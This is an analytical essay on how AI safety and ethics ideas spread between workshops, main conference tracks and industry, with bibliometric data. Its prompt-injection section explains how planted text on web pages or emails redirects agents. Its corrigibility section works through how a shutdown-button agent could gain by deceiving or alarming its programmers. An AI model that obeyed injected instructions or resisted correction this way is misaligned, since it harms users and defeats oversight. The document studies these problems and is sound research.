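Some organisations assumed that someone else was responsible for security. Many security analysts expected popular machine learning software to be secure already because large companies had released it, and one organisation that rented its models expected the provider to make them robust. The typical organisation was probably even less prepared than these 28, since 22 of them were in fields where security is especially important, such as finance and health care.

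The interviewers also asked each organisation which attack would damage it most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and two chose adversarial examples. (The published counts add up to 29, one too many, but that hardly affects the comparison.) Kumar and colleagues thought the fear of poisoning might be partly due to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began posting abuse within a day. Researchers had discussed corrupted training data at the 2007 workshop, years before Tay, so the chatbot's public failure may have done more to spread the concern than the workshop did.

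A larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), supports the demand view more directly. Of the 139 practitioners surveyed, about 17% had seen someone get around one of their AI systems, though only five described a clear attack on machine learning, and some of those cases may have been accidents. The survey counted up to seven kinds of protection at each organisation, such as documentation and incident response plans. Organisations had more of these protections if they had experienced an incident, expected to become a target or had got further in putting models to use. Company size made no clear difference to the number of protections.

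This fits the idea that need drives adoption, but the survey covered only one point in time. A company that watches its systems closely will notice more incidents, so some of the protection may have come before the incidents. People who already knew about attacks on machine learning also reported more protection at their organisations, so research and teaching may have helped too.

However, that knowledge may not have come from machine learning conferences. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about these attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The study had only 12 participants, some recruited at a conference in 2023, so the finding is only suggestive.

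The largest AI developers have changed a good deal since Kumar's interviews. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report published with the model, Anthropic compares the model's vulnerability to malicious attacks with that of earlier models. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra against methods that got past its models' safeguards in earlier rounds of testing. Most such tests use text meant to make a model break its rules, rather than pictures with invisible changes. It is much less clear how far ordinary banks and hospitals have caught up.

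### Prompt injection

A developer who builds a product on a language model usually writes instructions for it, such as "translate whatever the user types." The model receives these instructions and the user's words together as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker adds text that gets the model to ignore the developer's instructions and follow the attacker's instead.

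Willison (2022), a software developer, named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone inserts a database command through a website form. He argued that the new attack mattered in practice because developers were already building software on GPT-3. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used the model, and strangers soon made it post things the startup had not intended. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he wanted to be sure he could secure such software before releasing any.

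Within ten weeks, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro had posted *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), a study of attacks that give the model a new task or make it reveal the developer's instructions. They found that people with little skill could do either with simple handwritten text. The paper appeared at the ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS that year. The workshop accepted over 100 papers and gave ten of them, including this one, best-paper awards, according to *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, an account by AE Studio, the company behind the research.

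Supporters of workshops can make a good case from these dates. A workshop took up the subject within months, and later researchers used the paper presented there. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the first systematic study, although Willison's original post had already mentioned an academic paper on the same problem. Research in larger venues followed, as the workshop view predicts. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), which cites both Willison and the workshop paper, appeared at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, in 2024. The references in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) include a set of tests for agents at NeurIPS and a defence at ICML in 2025.

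The same history supports the demand view equally well. Perez and Ribeiro explained that companies were using language models in products for many customers, and that few people had studied what malicious users could do to these models. They chose GPT-3 because it was the most widely used. The workshop's announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, invited research on resisting adversaries in general and did not mention prompt injection. The organisers gave the paper a suitable venue but had not foreseen its subject.

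OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, put prompt injection first in its 2023 list for language-model applications. A developer who first heard of the problem that year probably heard of it from OWASP or Willison rather than from a workshop.

Prompt injection became a more serious commercial problem when models began to read other people's text and act on it. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) explains that browser plugins and email programs had given attackers a new way to reach models. An attacker can now put an instruction on a web page or in a message that the model reads for its user, without talking to the model directly. A translation program that obeys such an instruction just produces a silly translation, but an agent with access to someone's email or bank account can do real damage.

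OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) wrote that his biggest question was how the browser would deal with prompt injection, and complained that the launch announcement had said little about it. Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, responded with a long public post. For Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, Anthropic measured resistance to prompt injection in coding, computer use and web browsing, and reported that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in that area.

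Companies are working on prompt injection but have not solved it. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that an OWASP researcher at a trade conference in June 2026 still considered it an "unresolved problem". Two months later, Underhill (2026) wrote in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack agents. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports that defences that do well on standard tests often fail against attackers who can keep adapting.

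The most recent workshops fit the demand view better than the 2022 workshop does. In the call for papers for Agents in the Wild, a 2026 workshop at ICML, the organisers first named agents already in use, including OpenAI's Operator, and added that safety and security research "still lags behind", so by their account the products came before the research.

### Whether demand depends on earlier research

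Supporters of workshops can fairly reply that even if demand decides which ideas companies adopt, companies can choose only from ideas that someone has already developed. When OpenAI needed a model that followed instructions, its researchers had already been working on human feedback for several years. Without that work, the company might have settled for training the model only to imitate human examples, or taken longer to produce a model people wanted to use.

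Prompt injection is an even better example for this view. *SecPO* (2026) proposes a defence based on adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues had tried on handwritten digits in 2014. It also cites an earlier defence, SecAlign, which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that ignores the planted instruction, a method descended from learning from human comparisons. So research that most companies had no use for in 2020 became useful once they were selling agents. The AI Act may be a similar case, since its training summaries include some of the same information as datasheets, though it isn't clear that its drafters drew on datasheets.

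The reply is right about early research, but it is a weaker argument for the influence of workshops. The main papers on reward learning and adversarial examples appeared in main tracks, and companies paid for much of the work. A workshop deserves credit only if an idea would have faded without it before anyone needed the idea. That seems unlikely for reward learning, which had a paid team at OpenAI, but more plausible for the ideas of the scattered researchers whom FAT/ML brought together.

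The demand view can be made to fit almost any outcome, because once companies have adopted an idea, someone can always find a need that it met. Most of the organisations in Kumar's interviews called AI security important but would not assign anyone to it. A need that people merely acknowledge is therefore a poor guide to what they will do. Anyone using the demand view to predict adoption has to identify something with a date, such as a law coming into force, a damaging incident or a rival's successful product.

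The view that products and laws drove adoption predicts what companies do better than what researchers publish. Safety papers did become more common after 2023, when chatbots were already popular products, but work on adversarial examples had grown for years although hardly any customers were asking for it. The problem was puzzling, and a doctoral student needed only a trained network and a set of pictures to start on it.

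## The view that workshops left some ideas at the margin

Workshops may have kept some safety ideas marginal. A workshop lets a conference meet some of the demand for a new topic without changing its main programme. People who care about the topic get an audience for a day, and main-track referees can go on treating it as someone else's subject. If those people then set up their own websites or conferences, they have even less reason to send papers to the main track.

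Ideas could stay at the margin through confinement or withdrawal. In confinement, authors want to publish in the main track, but referees reject their papers and a workshop is the best venue they can get. In withdrawal, authors stop submitting to the main track because they would rather work and talk among themselves. Accepted papers can't be used to tell the two apart, since the topic is missing from the proceedings in both cases.

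Submissions would be more informative. Under confinement, referees should reject papers on the topic more often than comparable papers on other subjects, while under withdrawal they should receive few papers on it. ICLR posts rejected papers and their reviews online, so researchers could make this comparison for at least one of the three conferences. But authors who expect a hostile review may not submit, which would look like withdrawal.

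### Corrigibility and agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, which choose whatever action best serves their goals. One of its subjects is corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the term in *Corrigibility*. They argued that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist correction, because it will achieve more of it if it keeps running and its goal stays the same. They wanted a system with no incentive to resist, which they thought much safer than one that wants to resist but can't.

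"Corrigibility" studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but it should neither prevent nor cause the press. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too. Unless someone presses the button, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

An obvious design gives the agent its normal reward if nobody presses the shutdown button and a separate reward for shutting down if somebody does. The size of the shutdown reward is hard to set. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent gets 10 points for carrying on and 2 for shutting down, and that there is a 50% chance its programmers will press the button. Its expected score is 6 if it behaves honestly. If deceiving the programmers lowers the reward for carrying on to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 =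 8.3, so it deceives them. Raising the shutdown reward to 20 creates the opposite problem. The expected score for honest behaviour is then 15, but the agent can raise it to 18.9 by alarming the programmers into a 90% chance of pressing the button, even if this also lowers the reward for carrying on to 9.

If shutting down is also worth 10 points, the agent gains nothing from either trick. It is then indifferent to whether the button is pressed, which solves part of the problem. But as *Human Control* (2023) explains, an indifferent agent won't necessarily keep the button working or avoid building new agents that ignore it. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements, and called the problem "wide-open".

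MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced that a workshop on AI and ethics had accepted the paper. The workshop took place in January 2015 at AAAI, a large general AI conference. AAAI formally published its workshop papers, so the team could not easily have submitted the same paper to a main track later, though they may never have planned to.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also took up the problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which considers a robot that is unsure what a person wants. If the person tries to switch it off, the robot can treat this as a sign that it is about to make a mistake, and so has a reason to allow the shutdown. The paper appeared at an AAAI workshop in early 2017 and later that year in the proceedings of IJCAI, another general AI conference.

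Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. They imagined an agent instructed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the related objection that the off-switch result assumes the robot is already trying to serve the person, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

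By 2018 there were enough proposals that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) could sort them into groups. Besides indifference, it lists designing agents to act as if shutdown will never happen, and testing continuously to catch misbehaviour early.

At the largest conferences, however, agent foundations stayed rare. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify main-track papers at ten AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. It defined safety narrowly, as research on the misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems, and found 2,182 such papers, of which only 37 were about agent foundations. The topic's share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020, when there were only 34 safety papers, to 0.6% in 2025. Those shares imply about 6 papers on agent foundations in 2020 and 8 in 2025, so the number barely changed while the rest of safety research grew.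 The topic clearly fails the test of a rising share of main-track papers, though the count leaves out IJCAI and some other conferences that published this kind of work.

In January 2026, eleven years after the first paper on corrigibility, Nayebi presented a major new result on the problem, again at an AAAI workshop. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, he gave an agent five separate goals, weighted so that deference to people counts for more than usefulness. He proved that this design meets the 2015 requirements in a version of the off-switch game, and that no agent maximising a single reward can meet all of them in every setting of the kind he considered.

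### Whether safety researchers were kept out or stayed away

Some evidence suggests that workshops left certain ideas at the margin. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion. Referees with this attitude would probably have judged a paper about hypothetical agents and shutdown buttons harshly. But attitudes have changed, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students.

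The evidence for withdrawal is more direct. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities usually gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy with other things. None of these is a complaint about referees, although the researchers might have learned to write the papers if the conferences had welcomed them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Many researchers post their findings on LessWrong, a web forum where they get comments much sooner. MIRI, where three of the 2015 paper's four authors worked, announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default.

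In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a larger pattern that includes these habits. They call people concerned with catastrophic risks from AI an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. A student can therefore discover the subject, get career advice and publish research without attending a machine learning conference. The community did use conferences to reach a wider audience, as with the $100,000 in prizes at the 2022 NeurIPS ML Safety workshop.

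Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to measure how referees treated safety papers, so their account can't rule out confinement. It does show that the community had other ways to grow, which makes withdrawal seem the better explanation for agent foundations after the first few years. The 2015 workshop is also hard to blame, because without it the paper would probably have appeared only on MIRI's website.

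### Corrigibility in the companies' own rules

Corrigibility stayed rare in proceedings, but it has reappeared in AI companies' documents on how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 also makes the company's models subject to human oversight.

The resemblance alone doesn't show that either company took the idea from the 2015 paper. Better evidence would be a citation, a record of the drafting or an account by one of the drafters. The idea could plausibly have reached the companies through people, since Ahmed and colleagues found members of the safety community throughout the technology industry. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent safety researchers say that the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, another author of the 2015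 paper, influenced their decision to join the field. But a company also has a commercial reason to want a product it can correct, and its staff could have reached the same rule without reading about shutdown buttons.

The aim seems to have spread further than the mathematics. Both companies write their rules in ordinary language and train their models to follow them. Nayebi objects that learning from feedback or from a written constitution merges every rule into a single learned score, with no guarantee that obeying a shutdown command will outweigh finishing a task. If the 2015 paper did influence the companies, an idea can reach practice while remaining marginal in research, and a count of main-track papers would not have shown that influence.

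### Research on racial harm

Researchers who study racial harm also publish largely in separate venues, though theirs are fully reviewed conferences. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that treated race as a subject and not just as a label in a dataset. Three ethics conferences, including FAccT, published 139 of these (55%), but only 2.5% of all the papers in the study. Language technology conferences published 85. The four machine learning conferences, which include AAAI, published 30, or about 1 in 1,800 of their nearly 53,000 papers.

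Some of the gap between 55% and 2.5% is to be expected, because any specialist conference publishes a disproportionate share of the research on its own subject. A better comparison is with ethics research as a whole, about 34% of which appeared at the same three conferences. Research on racial harm was therefore considerably more concentrated there than other ethics research.

Race was also almost absent from safety research. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned it, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this gap follows from the study's definitions, which put most work on social bias under ethics. But some of the papers on racial harm reported that safety measures, including toxic language filters and alignment training, can harm speakers of African American English. These papers presented this as an ethics problem, so a developer who reads only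 safety papers could miss a fault in a safety tool.

The venue counts do not depend on how the study divided ethics from safety. But they have gaps, because the study gave the models only titles and abstracts, and had them check for race only in papers already classed as ethics or safety.

Differences in method may explain some of the concentration. Of the 77 papers that named Black or African-diaspora communities, 21% drew on participants, 19% on systems in use and 14% on audits. For safety papers, each figure was about 1% or less, and 94% relied on automated measurements. A referee used to benchmark scores may not know how to judge interviews, and may reject a good paper. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, go further and argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what can appear in mainstream computer science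 publications.

Both explanations suggest that these ideas were confined to the margin, but it is also plausible that researchers withdrew by choice. FAccT has referees from law and the social sciences, and an author may choose it because those referees will understand the work. Silva and Oduro had no data on rejected papers, so their study can't show how many authors tried a machine learning conference first. The study also didn't cover workshops, and is relevant to them only indirectly, because FAccT grew out of one.

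### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the separation between safety and ethics researchers. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They classed authors whose papers matched only safety keywords as safety researchers, those whose papers matched only ethics keywords as ethics researchers, and everyone else as "mixed". They then linked the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers to their co-authors.

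They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors of the same kind, which was well above what chance would produce. For safety researchers taken alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. (The overall figure is higher than both, probably because of how it counts collaborations between mixed authors.)

They also counted the steps between people, where co-authors are one step apart and a co-author's other co-authors are two. Within five steps, they could connect 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

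The appendix to Roytburg and Miller's 2025 preprint gives some reason to doubt that this reflects a barrier between the fields. Within five steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers were connected, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Ethics research may simply be a looser network of many small groups that seldom write together.

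Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence arises because a few prolific authors connect everyone. Also, 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, which is a large share for two fields described as separate.

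The high rate of collaboration within each field is still good evidence of some separation, but it is weak evidence about people who work on catastrophic risk, because Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety included robustness and all methods of explanation. Silva and Oduro compared the two studies and found that their own narrower screening had classed only 27% of the matched "safety" papers as safety.

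Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers and found that safety and ethics papers had become more similar, mainly because safety papers had moved towards ethics. They caution that AI writing tools may have made everyone's abstracts sound alike. They also describe "compartmentalized coexistence", in which two groups attend the same conference but keep to parallel sessions and avoid each other's hard questions. One would expect that arrangement to produce similar subjects but few joint papers.

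Workshops could have contributed to the divide between the two fields by letting each group meet separately. The network study can't test this, because its data begin in 2020, after both fields had held workshops for years, and leave out non-archival workshop papers. Roytburg and Miller see workshops as part of the remedy. They want joint workshops and conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with referees from both sides. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society co-hosted a workshop of roughly this kind for safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability. Ahmed opened the discussion with her account of the safety community.

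### The case for separate venues

Supporters of separate venues reply that a topic can be better off at the margin than in front of referees unsuited to judge it. A main-track referee in 2015 could reasonably have asked for experiments that no one could run because the agents did not exist. FAccT can find a lawyer to review a legal argument, which is harder for a conference that needs thousands of machine learning referees.

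This protection has a drawback, because outsiders also catch mistakes and know of earlier work. Transformer reports complaints from researchers in language technology that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" existing methods because they take little part in mainstream conferences. A separate venue is probably most useful while researchers are still working out a subject's methods, and less useful once other researchers could use or correct the results.

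Evidence also suggests that separate venues did not draw ethics research away from the main conferences. It stayed at 5 to 7% of all accepted papers from 2020 to 2025, and Silva and Oduro conclude that ethics "did not retreat into its own venues". The share of ethics papers published at the three ethics conferences fell from 40% in the first half of that period to 32% in the second, though it would have been expected to rise if researchers were withdrawing.

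However, the 5 to 7% includes the ethics conferences. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, the share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Ethics papers did appear at machine learning conferences, but almost half of those at NeurIPS and ICML were about privacy, which researchers can often study with proofs and standard datasets. Papers on governance, participation and accountability, the topics that look least like machine learning, were common at FAccT but rare at machine learning conferences.

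## Which came first, workshop papers or main-track papers

If topics move from workshops into the main track, as Ngo argued, workshop papers on a topic should become common a few years before main-track papers. If products or laws drive both, the two should rise at about the same time. If organisers propose workshops on topics that are already popular in the main track, main-track papers should rise first. Paper counts give some evidence of this order, but better evidence of how much a topic grew.

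### NeurIPS papers from 2015 to 2022

Ngo counted a main-track paper towards a topic if its title contained a keyword, such as "fairness" or "bias", but counted a workshop paper if its workshop had a related theme, whatever the paper's title. In 2015 and 2016, each of the three topics below had at most six papers a year, with one exception. Privacy had 21 papers in 2016, 19 of them at workshops.

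| Year | Fairness: workshop | Fairness: main track | Privacy: workshop | Privacy: main track | Interpretability: workshop | Interpretability: main track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 24 | 10 | 14 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 2018 | 109 | 16 | 72 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 2019 | 78 | 36 | 75 | 13 | 0 | 6 |
| 2020 | 113 | 36 | 138 | 12 | 4 | 19 |
| 2021 | 118 | 50 | 113 | 15 | 23 | 18 |
| 2022 | 310 | 71 | 76 | 27 | 0 | 24 |

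Fairness best fits the view that workshop papers came first. Workshop papers on fairness rose from 24 to 109 in 2018, and main-track papers rose from 16 to 36 a year later. But fairness research remained largely in workshops. When the total number of fairness papers more than doubled in 2022, 192 of the 213 additional papers were workshop papers.

Workshop papers on privacy peaked at 138 in 2020 and fell to 76 by 2022, while main-track papers rose from 12 to 27. Ngo took the 2022 figures as a sign that the discussion was shifting into the main track. But the main track gained only 15 papers while the workshops lost 62, so most of the lost workshop papers were not replaced by main-track papers with "privacy" in the title. Interpretability shows no order between the two tracks, because its workshop papers appeared intermittently.

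The clearest shift from workshops to the main track was in causal inference, which researchers use to ask, for example, whether a bank would have made a different decision if a customer had been younger. Between 2019 and 2022, workshop papers on causal inference fell from 58 to 19, while main-track papers rose from 20 to 61. Even in this field, the main track already had six papers in 2015, when Ngo counted none at workshops.

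### How much of the growth came from the conference

The table gives numbers of papers rather than shares, and NeurIPS was growing quickly. In 2018 the main track accepted about 1,010 papers, and 16 of them (1.6%) had a fairness keyword in the title. In 2022 it accepted 2,671, according to Silva and Oduro, and 71 of them (2.7%) had one. The number of fairness papers grew by a factor of 4.4, but their share grew by a factor of only 1.7.

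If fairness papers had kept their 2018 share, NeurIPS would have accepted about 42 of them in 2022. The conference's growth therefore accounts for about 26 of the 55 extra papers, and the increase in the topic's share accounts for about 29.

The increase was also uneven. NeurIPS accepted 36 fairness papers in both 2019 and 2020, but the main track grew from about 1,430 papers to 1,898, so their share fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. It was still only 2.1% in 2021. This makes it hard to say when a sustained rise began. The counts are also so small that chance could easily have made the 2018 total 12 or 20 instead of 16.

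The same correction weakens the evidence on privacy. Main-track papers on privacy more than doubled between 2018 and 2021, from 7 to 15, but their share stayed between 0.6% and 0.9%. The share reached 1.0% in 2022, so the shift that Ngo described depends heavily on one year. Correcting the workshop counts would require the total number of workshop papers each year, which depends on how many workshops the chairs accept.

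### Why yearly counts can't settle the order

Workshops' apparent one-year lead in fairness rests on very little data. Six years of counts give five year-to-year changes, so pairing each change in workshop papers with the next year's change in main-track papers leaves only four pairs: 85 and 20, −31 and 0, 35 and 14, and 5 and 21. Their correlation, which would be 1 if the two always moved together and about 0 if they were unrelated, is 0.70. With four pairs, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least this high about 15% of the time. Pairing each main-track change with the next year's workshop change gives 0.46. The counts slightly favour a workshop lead, but they would look much the same if something else, such as news coverage of biased software, had increased both.

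Submission deadlines also complicate the comparison. NeurIPS main-track papers are due around May and workshop papers in late summer or autumn, for the same meeting in December. A researcher who has an idea in June can therefore present it at a workshop that year but must wait until the next year for the main track. Workshops would seem to lead by a year even if everyone took up the idea at the same time and the workshops influenced nobody.

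The workshop version of a paper can also come after the main-track version. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in 2026 was open to papers that the ICML main conference had already accepted.

A change in workshop themes can also move the figures more than any change in research. Interpretability went from 23 workshop papers in 2021 to none in 2022, and Ngo suggested that different workshop themes might explain the fall. Every paper at a themed workshop counts, so the chairs can add or remove dozens of papers by accepting or rejecting one proposal. The figures also depend on which topic a workshop's papers are counted under. In the previous year's edition, Ngo listed a 2020 workshop called *Algorithmic Fairness Through the Lens of Causality and Interpretability*, which could fit any of three topics. Interpretability had only four workshop papers that year, so most of this workshop's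 papers were probably counted under another topic.

The counts miss some of the most important early workshops. FAT/ML first met in 2014, a year before the counts begin, and met outside NIPS in 2015 and 2016, so the table makes fairness workshops appear to start in 2017. The table also shows no interpretability workshop papers for 2016, although NIPS hosted *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems* that December.

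Searching main-track titles for keywords misses some fairness papers and may include unrelated ones. Moritz Hardt, who co-founded FAT/ML, and two colleagues published "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" in the NIPS main track in 2016. It became one of the best-known papers on fairness, but its title contains neither "fairness" nor "bias". "Bias" also has a statistical meaning, so some papers that match may have nothing to do with discrimination.

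A better test would follow individual papers. For each workshop paper, researchers could look for later main-track papers by the same authors on the same idea and compare when each version first appeared. They would also need a comparison group of main-track papers with no workshop version, since many ideas reach the main track directly.

### Responsible AI papers since 2019

More recent counts cover more conferences but leave out the comparison with workshops. The AI Index's *Responsible AI* (2026) used keywords to find papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. The total rose every year, from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. The largest topic in 2025 was security and safety (641 papers), followed by fairness and bias (462), transparency and explainability (405), and privacy and data governance (248). A paper can count towards more than one topic.

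Most of this growth again came from the conferences getting larger. Silva and Oduro collected 5,417 papers from the same six conferences for 2020 and 15,945 for 2025. Dividing the AI Index's totals by these numbers gives 9.0% for 2020 and 9.5% for 2025. Fairness rose from 1.8% to 2.9% and security and safety from 3.1% to 4.0%, but transparency stayed at 2.5% and privacy fell from 2.3% to 1.6%.

The AI Index also describes the share at the four general conferences as flat since 2019, at about 8%. That is hard to reconcile with the previous edition of *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025), which reported that the share at NeurIPS fell from 13.8% to 9.0% between 2023 and 2024 while the share at ICML rose from 3.4% to 8.2%. Interest is unlikely to have moved so sharply in opposite directions at two similar conferences. Differences in how the keywords matched papers may explain some of these changes,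 so small changes in the AI Index's shares are weak evidence of a change in interest.

### The rise of safety research after 2023

Silva and Oduro's study is a better guide to the main track, because it used language models to judge what each paper was about. It covers 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025, after dropping 54 that lacked a usable abstract. The papers came from four conferences on machine learning, three on language technology and three on ethics. The study excluded workshops, so it can show when a topic rose in the main track but not whether it rose earlier in workshops.

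A language model first used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability, and everything else. Unclear cases went into ethics or safety so that the next stage could correct any mistakes. This produced 8,374 candidates. A second model with longer instructions then classified ethics or safety as a side note, one of several equal goals, or the main goal of each paper. Removing the papers where it was a side note left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

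Silva and Oduro repeated both stages on samples with a model from a different developer. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions about which papers to keep as candidates and 85% of decisions about side notes. Most papers pass the side-note test, so much of the agreement on it could be chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score was only 0.46. One of the researchers then labelled 131 cases in which the models disagreed and sided with the study's own model in 96. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the first-stage candidates showed the same upward trend as the confirmed papers, so the second stage did not create the trend.

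Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Their share grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled. In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers.

| Group of safety topics | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of safety papers | Main topics within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 779 | 35.7% | Interpretability (761), monitoring (18) |
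| Robustness, defence and systemic control | 549 | 25.2% | Red-teaming (422), adversarial robustness (127) |
| Capability control and unlearning | 398 | 18.2% | Alignment training (398) |
| Threat modelling and evaluations | 259 | 11.9% | Safeguards (124), harm and trustworthiness evaluations (91), scheming and deception (14), dangerous-capability evaluations (11) |
| Scalable oversight and value learning | 132 | 6.0% | Scalable oversight (113), multi-agent safety (19) |
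| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% | Agent foundations (37) |
| Technical governance and policy | 28 | 1.3% | Policy and governance (21), strategy and forecasting (6) |

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave, and scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly. Scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk and the control of untrustworthy models together account for only 28 papers. The number at these conferences is probably higher, because the study excluded the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers often publish new tests.

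Part of the rise comes from how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro put attacks on image classifiers under reliability but attacks on large language models under safety. A researcher who studied altered pictures in 2020 and attacks on chatbots in 2024 would be counted as moving into safety. This may be one reason the AI Index, which has a broader category of security and safety, shows a much smaller increase in share. Roytburg and Miller, who counted robustness as safety throughout, found almost equal numbers of papers with only safety keywords (2,874) and only ethics keywords (2,959), while Silva and Oduro found about half as many safety papers as ethics papers.

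Robustness and defence, capability control, and threat modelling together grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Silva and Oduro link the growth of red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the release of chat models.

Workshops on these subjects began long before the sudden rise in main-track papers. *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* dates from 2016 and *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* from 2017. The delay of six or seven years, followed by such a sudden rise, makes it doubtful that these workshops caused it. The ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS was closer in time, but it took place within two weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so yearly counts can't separate their effects. ChatGPT is the more likely explanation, because it gave thousands of researchers a new kind of system to study, while the workshop accepted just over 100 papers.

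### Privacy

Privacy research at these conferences is older than the workshops of 2016. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed differential privacy, which works by adding random noise to a computation. Suppose two datasets are identical except for one person's record. A computation is differentially private if, for any set of possible results S,

P(result in S from the first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S from the second dataset),

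and the same holds with the datasets swapped. The number ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, including someone's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%.

Kamalika Chaudhuri and Claire Monteleoni applied differential privacy to logistic regression, a standard method for sorting cases into two classes, in a NIPS main-track paper in 2008. ICML's workshop on the theory and practice of differential privacy came in 2016. That same year, Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google published a practical way to train neural networks with differential privacy, at a computer security conference. So the definition, an early application to machine learning and one of the main methods for neural networks all reached fully reviewed venues without needing a NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR workshop.

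Workshops helped broaden privacy research. Ngo's list of privacy events includes one on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. The number of workshop papers on privacy increased fivefold in 2018, the year the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, so the law may have encouraged both the workshops and the research they attracted.

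The two best sources disagree about whether a sustained rise followed, so it is hard to claim that workshops on privacy predicted one. Silva and Oduro found that privacy stayed near 22% of ethics papers throughout their period, which implies that it rose from about 1.0% of all accepted papers in 2020 to about 1.3% in 2025. The AI Index's counts imply a fall.

### The two waves of interpretability

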